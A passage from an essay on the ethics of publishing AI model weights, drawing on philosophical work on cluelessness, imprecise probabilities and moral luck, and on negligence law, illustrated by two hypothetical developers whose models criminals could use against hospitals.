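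A story about the long-run effects of releasing a model on Tuesday is just as plausible if the release is on Wednesday. But a story in which an attacker uses a published model to search hospitals doesn't work if the model is withheld, because the attacker doesn't have it. The case against publishing depends on how attackers work, and the case for it depends on how hospitals work, so there is no reason for the two to be equally strong. Greaves knows of no plausible principle that requires people to give a claim and its denial equal probabilities whenever the arguments are inconclusive.

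Greaves also observes that such cases are common. A government deciding whether to raise taxes to pay for schools has good arguments on both sides and no agreed way to weigh them, as does a person choosing a job. Most people put up with this, and someone who froze at every such decision would seem unwell. Greaves leaves open whether people who feel clueless about the long-run effects of their charity are making a similar mistake.

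### A release decision with a range of probabilities

Suppose the developer sums up all these effects in one number. Compared with withholding, publication brings a near-term benefit of +5. Its long-run effect is either +100 or −100. If p is the probability of the good outcome, the expected value of publishing is:

EV = 5 + 100p − 100(1 − p) = 200p − 95

The developer's advisers have all read the same evidence, but their values for p range from 0.4 to 0.7, and the developer can find no good reason to prefer one of them. It could represent its belief by the whole range, an approach philosophers call imprecise probabilities. The expected value then ranges from −15 to +45. Because it is negative when p is below 0.475 and positive when p is above that, it does not settle the decision.

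If the developer uses the midpoint of the range, the result depends on whether the range is written as probabilities or as odds, which is the same problem as with the coloured books. The midpoint of the developer's probabilities is 0.55, which gives an expected value of +15. If the range were 0.3 to 0.64 instead, the midpoint of the probabilities would give an expected value of −1, but averaging the odds would give a probability of about 0.52 and an expected value of about +10.

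If a developer's options were exactly equal, one more unit of near-term benefit would decide between them. A developer without a verdict is in a different position, because raising the benefit from 5 to 6 only moves the range of expected values to between −14 and +46. Publishing would come out ahead at every probability only if the benefit exceeded 20 or new evidence raised the lowest probability above 0.475.

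Greaves compares three ways of making a decision from a range of probabilities. A liberal rule permits an option unless another option is better on every probability in the range, so the developer may publish or withhold. A restrictive rule permits an option only if no other option is better on any probability in the range, so both choices are wrong. On the third approach, there is no fact about whether publishing is permissible. Greaves finds this the most promising account of why such decisions feel so uncomfortable. She also takes seriously the sceptical view that the developer should pick a precise probability however it can and follow the result.

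### Mogensen's two charities

In *Maximal cluelessness* (2019; journal version 2021), Mogensen applies the liberal rule, which he calls the maximality rule, to a choice that looks easy. A donor can give to the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on average to grant the wish of a seriously ill child, or to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes mosquito nets. GiveWell estimated that the nets save a young child's life for about $4,500.

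But saving children's lives also affects population size, and the evidence is mixed on whether it raises or lowers it, because parents who expect their children to survive have fewer of them. It is also unclear whether a larger population would be good, since it would use up more resources but probably produce more inventions. Either effect could slightly change the chance that humanity dies out. Mogensen cites an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that reducing this chance by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. Compared with effects of that size, the life that the nets save hardly changes the total.

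Mogensen concludes that a donor who cares only about the total good, and whose probabilities are as imprecise as the evidence, need not prefer either the nets or the wishes. He admits that he cannot prove the probabilities must be spread so widely, and says his argument relies largely on intuition. He is inclined to believe that the usual ranking of such charities is right, but he lacks a decision theory that supports it without understating the uncertainty.

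The maximality rule also has faults, one of which appears when the developer adds a third option. Suppose this option, staged hosted access, has a near-term benefit of 1 and a long-run effect of +40 or −40, with the same probabilities as before.

| Probability of the good outcome | Withhold | Staged hosted access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0 | −7 | −15 |
| 0.475 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | +17 | +45 |

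With these numbers, staged access is not the best option at any probability. The maximality rule still permits it, because neither of the other options is better at every probability in the range. A stricter rule that allows only options that are best on at least one probability would exclude it. Many developers would still call staged access a sensible compromise, but they would need another reason to choose it, such as what they could learn from the trial, or a rule based on acceptable results across the whole range.

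### The argument from unawareness

Mogensen's donor at least knows what the possible effects are. Anthony DiGiovanni, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, argues that people are also unaware of many possible effects, and draws a more general conclusion. In June 2026 he put his argument in three premises:

1. *Normative.* To justify preferring one action to another because its total consequences are better, a person needs grounds to expect that an idealised version of herself, who could take every consequence into account, would give it the higher expected value. It is not enough that the action seems good by some rule of thumb.
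2. *Conceptual.* If her understanding of the consequences is too coarse, she has no argument for expecting that value to be higher, lower or equal. She should not make up a precise figure or insist on a best guess.
3. *Empirical.* Everyone's understanding of the consequences of any two actions is in fact that coarse.

It follows that nobody is justified in preferring one action to another on the ground that its total consequences are better. On that ground, the developer could not even justify withholding a model that is very good at attacking hospitals. It could still have other reasons to withhold the model, because the argument concerns only impartial comparisons of all consequences. DiGiovanni accepts that honesty and compassion, for instance, can still guide people.

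In August 2026 the Effective Altruism Forum published essays responding to the argument as part of *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026). DiGiovanni answered several of them in September.

Critics of the normative premise say that people can choose well without estimating total consequences, by following rules with a good record. Joanna Burch-Brown had made a similar point against Lenman in *Clues for Consequentialists* (2014), arguing on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences than others. A developer might follow the rule "test before you release". DiGiovanni replies that someone who relies on a rule has to explain why it should track total consequences. Testing has a record of preventing failures in the first months after release, but nobody has measured its effects over centuries.

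Several of the August essays argued that people have some good reasons for their choices even if they know nothing about total welfare. DiGiovanni agreed, but he thought the question was whether the reasons for an action outweigh those against it, and the developer already has good reasons on both sides. He also denied that the premise requires people to have a formal model or to know what their idealised selves would conclude. A rough, informal weighing would be enough if it favoured one side.

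Other critics reject the conceptual premise because they think rational people always have precise probabilities. Mogensen describes a pair of bets, devised by the philosopher Adam Elga, that supports this view. Suppose the probability that parliament passes a law lies between 0.3 and 0.7. One bet pays $15 if the law fails and loses $10 if it passes. The other pays $15 if it passes and loses $10 if it fails. Taken alone, each bet has an expected value between −$2.50 and +$7.50, so the maximality rule allows a person to refuse it. But someone who refuses both gives up a guaranteed gain of $5.

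DiGiovanni answers these arguments by questioning their shared assumption that what a person should do at one point in a sequence of choices depends only on the options still ahead. Without that assumption, someone who has refused the first bet can have a reason to accept the second. He finds the assumption much less plausible than his normative premise. Critics also say that people who use precise numbers make better decisions in practice. DiGiovanni replies that this begs the question, because anyone who defines "better" by averaging results over many decisions has already chosen precise weights for them. The bets show that imprecision can have drawbacks, but they don't help the developer choose between 0.4 and 0.7.

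One can give up precise numbers and still trust a best guess to be better than chance. In *Reasons to Act on Your Best Guess*, an essay for the August event, Michael Dickens points to people who are unusually good at forecasting world politics. Next year's politics will be new in many ways, yet most people accept past success as evidence that these forecasters will do well again. Dickens sees no point at which such evidence stops counting, even if it becomes much weaker for questions about the far future.

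DiGiovanni agrees that guesses about total consequences differ from ordinary forecasts only in degree, but thinks the difference is large enough to matter. Nobody has ever found out whether a guess about total consequences was right, whereas a forecaster soon learns the result of an election. Such guesses are also suspect because the possibilities that occur to people may be a biased sample. It is unclear how to weigh this suspicion against the success of forecasters. Someone might claim a better-than-chance intuition about how to weigh them, but that intuition would need to be justified in turn.

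Dickens's point is stronger for a release's near-term effects than for its distant ones. People can check forecasts of next year's attacks on hospitals, so a developer can learn which of its staff forecast them well. For effects a century away, DiGiovanni seems right that nobody has a track record to rely on.

Some critics of the empirical premise argue that if a developer has no idea which effects it has failed to think of, it should treat good and bad ones as equally likely and ignore them. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether these effects are good or bad overall is different from having evidence that they balance exactly. If the developer learns of a harm it had never considered, this should affect its view of what else it has missed. An exact balance before the discovery would be a coincidence, and the discovery would upset it.

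One reader saw this as good news, because a developer that learns which way it has been wrong can correct its estimate. DiGiovanni answered that the same evidence could support corrections in different directions. A developer that discovers a harm it missed may be too optimistic, or may just have found the worst of the harms already. In September he added that people are clueless because they have ambiguous information about effects they understand only roughly. If they had no information, it would be easier to defend the claim that the unknown effects cancel out.

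*The Train to Arbitraryland* (Buhler, 2026) asks how coarse a judgment about long-run effects can be before it becomes arbitrary. In the story, passengers on a train try to get off just before their preferences become arbitrary. Nearly all of them think they may refuse to press a button that is certain to wipe out humanity, assuming that extinction would be bad. At the next station, the choice is whether to stop a superintelligent AI from trying to do the same. If humanity survived the attempt, it might be better prepared for later dangers, just as small fires in a forest can prevent a worse large one. At a later station, the choice is whether to ask a government to take nuclear risks more seriously, and such side effects could easily outweigh the intended effect.

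Buhler's passenger gets off before the first realistic choice but cannot say exactly where the border is. DiGiovanni puts it where the comparison begins to depend on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. A reader objected that the story's early stations are easy only because they describe the actions by their long-run results. That is true of the first button, and developers never face such a button. Buhler's method is still useful to them because they can start from a case that seems clear and add one complication at a time. For example, a model that helps only people who poison water supplies should not be published. The answer is much less clear if the model also helps engineers protect the water and a rival will publish a similar one within a month.

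Another objection is that the argument makes no practical difference, because a developer that follows its best guess does better if it is not clueless and no worse if it is. But this holds only if total consequences are the developer's only concern. A developer that has promised its partners a longer trial has a reason to keep that promise, and it should not break it for a long-run benefit it has no grounds to expect.

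### Setting the unknown aside

In *Bracketing Cluelessness*, Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025) try to recover a verdict. They start from the common-sense view that people should base their decisions on the consequences they are not clueless about. The decision-maker considers each beneficiary separately and sets aside, or brackets, those for whom one option is better on some of the probabilities and worse on others. A beneficiary can be a person, a short period in a person's life, or a region of space and time. DiGiovanni co-wrote the paper but has doubts about the idea.

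In the release example, publishing gives today's patients a near-term benefit of +5 and has a long-run effect on future generations. Publishing is better for the patients whichever probabilities the developer uses. For future generations, its expected value ranges from −20 to +40 depending on the probabilities, so the developer sets that effect aside and publishes for the +5 benefit to patients. The developer sets it aside because it could be positive or negative, not because future people matter less. If the range had been +10 to +40, the developer would have had to count it.

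Bracketing also gives the expected answer about the two charities. In the paper's version, saving a child with nets is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. If effects on future generations are included, the nets are worth anything from −60 to 15 and the wish is worth 6, so we can't say which is better. Bracketing leaves those effects out, so the nets are better, at 10 to 1.

This simple version has a serious flaw. Suppose one option is certain to give a benefit worth 20 to either a northern city or a southern city, but nobody has any idea which. Another option gives 1 to the developer's customers and 10 to whichever city the first option would have left out. The first option always produces 20 in total, and the second only 11. But for each city, it is unclear which option is better, so the developer would ignore both cities and choose the second option for the sake of its customers. Kollin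 and colleagues therefore prefer a version that looks for the largest groups whose combined result is clear. In this example that group is everybody, so the developer would choose the first option. In the release example, the developer would still publish.

Hedden, a philosopher whose objection the paper discusses, would not accept that verdict. He would say that when it is unclear which option is better for future generations, the reasons concerning them have not balanced out, so adding a small benefit for somebody else need not decide the matter. This is why raising the developer's benefit from 5 to 6 made no difference earlier. Kollin and colleagues answer that he assumes what he needs to prove. They hold that beneficiaries for whom the comparison is unclear provide no reason in either direction, and they support this view mainly by pointing to the sensible answers it gives in cases like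 the charities.

A release is a less convincing case than the charities, because the result can depend on how the developer divides up the future. Suppose it looks at the next ten years separately and finds a clear expected loss of 8, mostly to hospitals that cannot repair their systems in time. The effect on everyone later then ranges from −12 to +48, so the total long-run effect is still −20 to +40. But now only the effect on later generations drops out, which leaves 5 − 8 = −3, so the developer should withhold the model. Kollin and colleagues say the divisions should be sufficiently fine, but a developer that wants to release its model has an incentive to keep them coarse.

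The near-term benefit of a release may also be unclear, whereas a donor can be confident that a mosquito net is good for the child who sleeps under it. A patient gains from the release if the hospital finds its flaws first and loses if an intruder does. If the effect on patients ranged from −3 to +8, the developer would have to set them aside as well, and would have no one left to base its decision on.

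Some writers defend a similar rule by arguing that effects nobody knows anything about should not influence a decision. In *The Cluelessness Horizon Argument*, an essay for the August event, Ville Kokko proposes that people decide by the consequences that come before the point where they are clearly clueless. DiGiovanni's September reply applies especially strongly to a release, because the developer does know something about how its model might help attackers or concentrate power, and cannot set these effects aside as if it knew nothing. These effects include the most serious harms that people fear from open weights.

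The less a developer knows about an effect, the wider the effect's range of probabilities and the easier it is to leave out. Kollin and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for sequences of choices may not always recommend gathering information that would bring more beneficiaries back into the comparison, even when this seems necessary. A developer following this rule could publish the weights to gain the +5 and never run the trial that would have revealed the loss of 8.

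## Moral luck and judgement by unforeseen results

A developer can take care in deciding to release a model and still see strangers use it to do something terrible. It seems fair to judge the decision by what the developer knew or could have found out. But most people also seem to think worse of someone who took a risk and killed somebody than of someone who took the same risk without killing anyone. Philosophers call this conflict the problem of moral luck.

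### The control principle

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) states the conflict in terms of a control principle, which holds that people can be morally judged only to the extent that what they are judged for depends on factors under their control. It follows that nobody should judge two people differently if they differ only in things neither controls. A man will probably stop blaming a woman for treading on his toes once he learns that somebody pushed her. Immanuel Kant similarly thought that a good will would still shine like a jewel even if its greatest efforts achieved nothing.

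People often break the principle that we should be judged only for what we control. Suppose two people each try to shoot someone dead, but one intended victim trips and the bullet misses. Most people blame the murderer more than the attempted murderer, though neither controlled the stumble. Similarly, if two motorists forget to have their brakes checked and the brakes fail, most people blame the one who hits a child more than the one whose road happens to be clear.

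These reactions are more than shock at bad news, because people can make the same judgements before they know the outcome. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) give the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a parent who leaves a baby in the bath with the water running. She can say in advance that she will have done something horrible if the baby drowns, and will merely have been negligent if it doesn't. A developer could likewise write down a verdict on its own release for each outcome before it publishes the weights.

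Nagel distinguished four kinds of luck, and *Moral luck and Computer Ethics* (Horner, 2009) discusses how they bear on computing. The examples in the table apply them to the release of an AI model.

| Kind of luck | What depends on luck | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Resultant | How an act turns out | Criminals pick one developer's model instead of an equivalent one |
| Circumstantial | The choices a person faces | One laboratory trains a dangerous model and has to decide what to do with it, while another never gets that far |
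| Constitutive | Character and abilities | The head of safety is cautious by temperament |
| Causal | The earlier events that determine an act | The upbringing and history behind each decision the staff make |

Nagel thought that anyone who applied the control principle to all four kinds of luck would find nothing left to judge. This should worry a developer that uses the principle to escape blame for strangers' crimes, because the principle also rules out credit for anything that depends on luck. The developer could not take pride in having cautious staff, for example. Most of what follows concerns resultant luck, where the principle is most plausible.

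### The lorry driver

The philosopher Bernard Williams, who introduced the term "moral luck", described a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Other people feel sorry for him and tell him he is not to blame, but they would find it strange if he felt only what a passer-by feels. Williams called the driver's special feeling agent-regret. Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, describes it as distress at the bad consequences of an act for which a person is causally but not morally responsible.

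Guilt involves the thought "I did wrong", whereas agent-regret involves the thought "I did this, and it would have been much better if I had done otherwise". Proof that the lorry driver was sober, attentive and driving slowly should therefore remove any guilt, but his agent-regret remains. Unlike a bystander who feels regret, he may also want to make amends to the child's family.

### Two developers

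Alder and Birch, the two developers in the earlier example, had the same evidence, ran the same tests, added the same safeguards and published equivalent models. Criminals choose Alder's model only because it comes first in an alphabetical list. They use it to shut down the computers of twenty hospitals, and patients die. Birch's model would have worked just as well, but nobody uses it for anything worse than spam.

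In the careful version of this story, both developers did everything anyone could reasonably have asked of them. In the careless version, both skipped a test that would have shown how well the model attacks hospital systems.

Neither developer controlled which model the criminals chose, so the control principle rules out judging Alder more harshly than Birch for the outcome. It doesn't excuse either developer for the risk it took, because each controlled whether to publish and how thoroughly to test.

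### Whether Alder deserves more blame

The legal philosopher Michael Moore rejects the control principle and thinks results change blame. People resent those who cause harm more than those who merely risk it, and feel guiltier when they have caused harm themselves. Moore thinks the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy.

He also suggests that people find the control principle appealing because they confuse a lack of control with freak events. A gunman who hits his target is not "lucky" in the ordinary sense because no hurricane-force wind blew the bullet aside. By this reasoning, a careless Alder deserves more blame than a careless Birch, since an attack on hospitals is a fairly normal result of publishing such a model. Harm that came through the birth of a burglar forty years later would have been a freak result. But Moore's argument gives little reason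 to blame a careful Alder, because there is no fault for the result to make worse.

Anyone who agrees with Moore has to explain how results affect blame, which is difficult when more than one cause would have been enough. If the criminals had used both models at once, and either would have been enough, theories of causation differ on whether Alder would have contributed less to the deaths than if the criminals had needed both. Matt Talbert discussed a similar case in 2024, in which two assassins shoot the same victim. He finds it implausible that we must choose a theory of causation before deciding how blameworthy each assassin is, and he concludes that the result doesn't affect their blameworthiness. His argument is especially relevant to AI models, because attackers often have several adequate ones to choose from.

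Michael Zimmerman keeps the control principle and explains why Alder seems more blameworthy than Birch by distinguishing the scope of responsibility from its degree. Alder is responsible for more things than Birch, including the deaths, but is no more blameworthy. This fits the two developers well, but Zimmerman takes the idea much further. A third developer, Cedar, could not afford the chips to train such a model but would have published one just as carelessly. In Zimmerman's view, Cedar is responsible for nothing but is as blameworthy as the other two.

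Most people would probably find that hard to accept. They could stop short of it by pointing out that a careless Birch exposed hospitals to danger, whereas Cedar exposed nobody. But Cedar avoided this only through luck in its circumstances, so they would have to explain why that luck matters and Birch's doesn't.

David Enoch argues for equal blame using the example of a basketball coach choosing who takes the last shot of a tied game. People can assess whether she chose rationally without knowing if the ball went in. Enoch thinks moral judgement can work the same way, and that this is useful because the quality of a choice predicts future conduct better than its result does. A regulator deciding which developer to trust with a more dangerous model would therefore have no reason to prefer Birch because of Alder's disaster.

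### When a bad result is evidence

Another explanation of the difference is that results only change what people know about the agent. Outsiders rarely see how careful a developer was, so they treat a disaster as a sign of carelessness. Often this is reasonable. Suppose reviewers think that releases of this kind carry either a 1 per cent or a 10 per cent chance of a major attack, and that the two figures are equally likely. After the attack with Alder's model, the probability that the higher figure is correct becomes:

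P(10% risk | attack) = (0.5 × 0.10) / (0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.01) ≈ 0.91

But Birch's model was equivalent, so the reviewers should also conclude that Birch's release was probably dangerous. The lack of harm from Birch's model lowers that probability only to about 90 per cent, if the two results are independent. This conclusion applies equally to both releases, so it does not make Alder worse than Birch. It also does not show that either developer should have known the risk was 10 per cent, because that depends on the evidence available before publication.

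We never know that real developers were equally careful, so after a disaster it makes sense to examine the records of the developer whose model the attackers used. If those records show the same care as other developers took, the bad result gives no further reason for blame.

### What Alder owes and what its staff should feel

Even if Alder and Birch are equally blameworthy, Alder may owe more. The philosopher Susan Wolf describes a "nameless virtue" of taking responsibility for the consequences of one's actions, even beyond what one is to blame for. She compares it to generosity, which means giving more than justice requires. Margaret Urban Walker argues that if people answered only for what they controlled, nobody could rely on them for much of the caring and cleaning up that human life requires.

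On this view, even if Alder was careful, it should help the hospitals rebuild, give investigators what it knows about the model, and explain to the families what happened. Birch now has evidence that its own model is dangerous, so it should warn its users and help hospitals fix the same weaknesses.

It is less clear who should pay. Suppose a hundred developers each release a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $100 million of damage. On average, one of the models will cause that damage. Its developer could pay the whole $100 million, or each of the hundred could pay $1 million into a common fund. The fund seems fairer if they all took the same risk. (Whether the law should make developers pay without proof of fault, known as strict liability, is a separate question.) But Alder would still have a duty to explain what happened, even if a fund paid for the damage.

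Henning Jensen defends treating the unlucky person more harshly without thinking them more blameworthy. His first reason is that everyone takes some small risks, and if people blamed every risk-taker as severely as those who caused harm, the required standard of care would be impossible to live with. His second is that people who have done harm restore their integrity by making amends. The first reason suits motorists better than developers. Releases of powerful models are few and deliberate, so people could scrutinise a careless Birch as closely as Alder.

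A company may not have feelings, but its staff do. In the careful version, Alder's staff should feel agent-regret but not guilt. It would be troubling if they reacted to the deaths just as Birch's staff did when they read the news. In the careless version, the staff of both companies should feel guilt, though Birch's staff may never feel it because nothing has made them reconsider the missing test.

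Critics of this view say that anyone who accepts that Alder's staff should blame themselves more has no good reason left to deny moral luck. This objection is much weaker if agent-regret is not a form of self-blame. A second objection is that people judge the unlucky person more blameworthy, as well as wanting that person to feel worse. Experiments can test this claim because it is about what people think.

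### What people think when they compare

In *No luck for moral luck* (2019), the philosophers Kneer and Machery reported experiments with people they recruited online in the United States. In one story, a mother leaves her two-year-old son standing beside a bath for five minutes while she answers the phone. In the unlucky version he drowns, and in the lucky version she finds him where she left him. The participants rated the mother's conduct on scales from 1 to 7.

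In the first experiment, 196 people each read only one version. Those who read about the drowning rated the mother's action as more wrong, thought her more blameworthy and wanted a heavier punishment. In the next, 95 other people read both versions and rated both mothers. Kneer and Machery later repeated this with 320 people and a different story, about a toymaker who buys paint from a supplier with a history of lead contamination and doesn't test it. In the unlucky version, three children die of lead poisoning. The table shows how many participants gave the lucky and the unlucky person the same ratings.

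| Judgement | Bath story (95 people) | Toymaker story (320 people) |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong the action was | 89% | 89% |
| How blameworthy the person was | 87% | 83% |
| How permissible the action was | 96% | 90% |
| How much punishment the person deserved | 64% | 55% |

Kneer and Machery also asked 89 people directly whether the two mothers were equally blameworthy, and 87 per cent said they were. Only 52 per cent thought the mothers deserved the same punishment.

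To find out why people judge differently when they see only one version, Kneer and Machery gave each of 566 people one version of the bath story. Those who read about the drowning put the probability of an accident at 59 per cent on average, against 47 per cent for those who read the lucky version. They did not think the mother had known more about the danger, but they agreed more strongly that she should have realised an accident was likely. Kneer and Machery attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how likely an event was after it has happened. A similar experiment with 254 people and the toymaker story showed the same pattern. Once Kneer and Machery allowed for these differences, the outcome of the story no longer had a significant effect on judgements of wrongness or blame, though it still affected judgements of punishment.

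After a real disaster, the public is like the people who read only one version. They hear about Alder's release but not Birch's, so they will probably overestimate how obvious the danger was. An inquiry could reduce this bias by examining a similar release that ended well. It could also ask some reviewers to estimate the risk from the pre-release records, without telling them the outcome.

The experiments have some limits. The mother and the toymaker were both careless, so the results apply most directly to the careless version of the two developers. People who read both versions of a story always read the unlucky one first. Kneer and Machery also mention unpublished findings that results influence people more when they are asked about "blame" than about being "blameworthy", and newspapers usually ask who is to blame. They add that most such research has involved people in Western countries.

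Although a survey cannot settle who is blameworthy, these experiments weaken the support for Moore's view, which relies heavily on ordinary reactions. Most people withdraw the harsher judgement when they see both cases together. The results for punishment are less reassuring for Alder, since between a third and a half of participants still distinguished the lucky person from the unlucky one. They may have thought punishment had other purposes, such as deterrence.

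### Luck in technology

Responsible innovation is a movement among researchers and funders to steer technology towards results that society wants. Sand and Copeland (2020), in *Luck as a challenge for the responsible governance of science and technology*, observe that its supporters have usually treated luck as an enemy, and so tried to control something that is by definition beyond control. They give the example of a pedestrian hit by a falling roof tile. She might just as unexpectedly have been hit by a sack of dollar bills, so it would have made no sense to ask beforehand whether she should wear a helmet or carry a bag.

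Unforeseen results can also be good. Sand and Copeland mention penicillin, which Alexander Fleming discovered partly by accident, and warn that attempts to exclude all luck could prevent such discoveries. A developer cannot fairly take credit for every good use of its model while blaming others for every bad one. If Alder is no more blameworthy for what its users did, then Birch would be no more praiseworthy if strangers used its model to find a cure for a disease, though it would be tempted to take the credit.

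Computing leaves particularly wide scope for luck. In *Moral luck and computer ethics: Gauguin in cyberspace*, Horner (2010) attributes this to the "logical malleability" of computers, meaning roughly that people can program them to do almost anything. This makes computer systems more complex and less reliable, and people use them in ever more settings. A general-purpose AI model is an extreme example.

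Horner also argues that some moral theories are more vulnerable to luck than others. A theory that ranks acts by their actual results would put Birch's release above Alder's. Theories based on expected results, on good character, or only on whether each developer did its duty would rank the releases equally. But a theory based on character is exposed to luck in another way, because people don't fully control their character.

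### The doomed scientist

In a 2020 essay introduced by Sand and Copeland, the physicist and philosopher Alexei Grinbaum considers how a scientist can live with being judged by unforeseen results. New technology is bound to have such results, and when they appear, people change their judgement of what she did years earlier. If the results are harmful, she cannot avoid being called thoughtless, however carefully she worked, and Grinbaum describes her as "ethically doomed".

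Grinbaum doesn't think more research can solve this problem. In 2008 the European Commission recommended that researchers study the impact of their work on present and future generations, but he thinks this is bound to fail because nobody can remove the uncertainty. He also thinks a scientist couldn't do good work if she worried constantly about how people will judge her later.

Grinbaum's remedy is to value trying more than succeeding, and to try wholeheartedly, by which he means being completely absorbed in the work and never acting merely out of habit. If a scientist has done everything she could, she need not be paralysed by fear of a bad result. The remedy is meant to help her live with moral luck, but Grinbaum accepts that if her work causes harm, the public will rightly hold her responsible.

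Sincerity could still become an excuse for not investigating. The mathematician W. K. Clifford illustrated this danger in 1877 with a shipowner who has doubts about an old ship. He talks himself out of them, watches the ship leave without worry, and collects the insurance money when it sinks. Clifford held that the man's sincere belief in the ship's safety did not excuse him, because he had no right to believe it on the evidence he had. He added that the shipowner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely.

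Grinbaum's own example raises the same worry. In a Jewish legend, the prophet Jeremiah builds a perfect artificial man, a golem, which warns him that people will no longer know whether a person they meet was made by God or by Jeremiah. Jeremiah, who had been too absorbed in the work to think of this, then unmakes the golem. A developer could similarly withdraw a model it hosts, but not one whose weights it has published, so a developer that plans to publish weights needs to think about the consequences before it finishes its work.

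Sand and Copeland interpret Grinbaum's standard more strictly. They take it to mean that scientists may act with confidence as long as they commit to assessing their work as thoroughly as they can. This rules out the shipowner's excuse, because someone who avoids an unwelcome test is not trying wholeheartedly.

But even the stricter standard is hard to apply from outside, since Grinbaum admits nobody can measure another person's sincerity. It also suits individuals better than companies. Five hundred employees may each be devoted to their own part of a release while nobody checks how the parts work together. An engineer at Alder might take comfort in knowing she did her best, but the hospitals need to see which tests the company ran and who was responsible for acting on the results.

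### Justification by success

Williams's other famous example is a fictional version of the painter Paul Gauguin, who leaves his family to pursue his art. He cannot know beforehand whether he has enough talent, or whether leaving will help him develop it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, Williams held that "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself".

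Williams thought that only some kinds of failure would show Gauguin's choice to be unjustified. If an injury stopped Gauguin from painting, this would be extrinsic luck, and no one would know whether his project could have worked. If he painted for years and turned out to have no great talent, the project itself would have failed through intrinsic luck, and his choice would have been unjustified.

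A developer might defend a risky release in the same way. Alder could say before publishing that its model will help thousands of hospitals repair their software, and that this success will justify the risk. After the attack, Alder could not convincingly describe the criminals' choice as extrinsic bad luck, like Gauguin's injury. Its project was to give strangers a powerful model in the expectation that they would use it well, so the project itself failed when strangers used the model to attack hospitals.

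The comparison is also weak because of who bears the risk. Gauguin gambles with his own life, though he also harms his family. Williams accepted that even a great success might not allow Gauguin to justify himself to the people he had hurt. Alder gambles mainly with other people's lives. The patients in the twenty hospitals had no say in the release, and those who died gain nothing if the model later protects a thousand other hospitals. Their families could reasonably ask why Alder was entitled to risk their relatives' lives, and Alder could not answer them by pointing to the model's later success.

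The developer also cannot use later success as a guide when making the decision. Suppose ten developers each take a gamble that has a 90 per cent chance of ending well. On average, nine will be able to say afterwards that success justified their choice, though all ten made the same choice for the same reasons. Those nine are also more likely to end up running large companies and arguing in public for taking such risks.

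Finally, it is unclear when a release has succeeded. A painter's reputation can rise and fall after his death, but his body of work is complete. People may go on using and modifying published weights for decades, so a release that looks successful after five years may look harmful after thirty. A developer that declares success after five years has chosen when to judge its own release, and it has an obvious interest in choosing a time when the results look good.

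## Legal liability and duties after release

The families of the patients who died in the attack that used Alder's model can sue long before anyone knows whether the release did more good than harm. A court can order Alder to pay without deciding how much blame it deserves, so moral luck is less of a problem in law than in ethics. Under negligence law, a company must pay if it failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable kind of harm, while under strict liability it must pay even if it took reasonable care.

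### What courts treat as foreseeable

Rane explains in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that judges came to expect people to consider the probable results of their actions, including how others will react, so foreseeable downstream effects also count toward liability. The test is whether a reasonable developer in the same position would have foreseen harm of that kind, not whether the developer actually foresaw it.

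Two well-known cases show what must be foreseeable for a defendant to be liable. In the *Wagon Mound* case (1961), oil from a ship spread across Sydney Harbour and caught fire during welding work. The ship's charterers did not have to pay for the burned wharf, because a reasonable person would not have expected that oil to burn on water. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left paraffin lamps beside an open manhole, and a boy knocked one in. Nobody could have expected the explosion that followed, but burns were a foreseeable result of leaving lamps near children, so the boy won. Similarly, Alder need not have foreseen that criminals would pick its model from an alphabetical list, because it is enough that an attack on hospitals was foreseeable.

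To decide how much care is reasonable, American courts sometimes use a formula that the judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947. A company is careless if it omits a precaution for which:

B < P × L

Here B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss, and P is the amount by which the precaution would reduce the loss's probability. Suppose a careless Alder skipped a test that, together with the safeguards it would have led to, would have cost $1 million and cut the chance of a $100 million attack from 10 to 5 per cent. The precaution was worth $5 million, so Alder should have taken it. But if experts' estimates of the reduction range from 0.1 to 5 percentage points, the precaution was worth between $100,000 and $5 million, and the formula doesn't determine whether Alder should have taken it.

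### How far American law reaches developers

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Yale law professor Ramakrishnan examines American tort law, which covers civil claims for injuries. He concludes that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers. States may decide that models are products, which would subject them to stricter rules, but no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service.

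If Alder was careless and the families sue it for negligence, Alder will point out that criminals carried out the attack. A stranger's crime can free a defendant from liability, but usually not when the danger of such a crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. The families also have to show that the test Alder skipped would have prevented the harm. Alder could reply that the criminals would have used Birch's model instead. If Alder was careful, it has a much simpler defence, that it was not negligent, and the families would get nothing from it.

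Ramakrishnan defends negligence partly because it is general. It can cover the open publication of weights, the theft of a model, or a developer's decision to give a dangerous model to the wrong customer, even if the model has no defect. He also thinks it accounts better for benefits to people who never pay the developer. Suppose that, after Alder has taken all reasonable care, publishing its model would earn the company $5 million, bring other people benefits worth $80 million, and cause $10 million of expected harm. Under strict liability Alder would expect to lose $5 million, so it would withhold a model that does far more good than harm. Under negligence it would publish, because it would not be liable for harm that occurred despite reasonable care.

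The main objection to negligence is that it also permits releases that do more harm than good. If the benefits to other people were only $2 million, publishing would cost society $3 million overall, but Alder could take reasonable care, earn its $5 million and leave the victims with the losses. A court could in theory find the decision to publish careless in itself, but courts are better at judging whether a company omitted a particular precaution than whether a whole activity was worthwhile. Legal scholars who favour strict liability include Gabriel Weil and, for catastrophic harm, Renee Henson. The dispute depends largely on how much harm remains after reasonable care, which nobody has measured for powerful models.

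Ramakrishnan admits that negligence law rarely covers purely financial or emotional losses, so a consumer defrauded by a badly made AI sales agent may have no claim. He proposes that courts extend the duty of care to cases where a model does something that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, and that they let juries infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction. The second change would do little for Alder's victims, because the model did what the criminals asked.

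### The EU's revised rules on defective products

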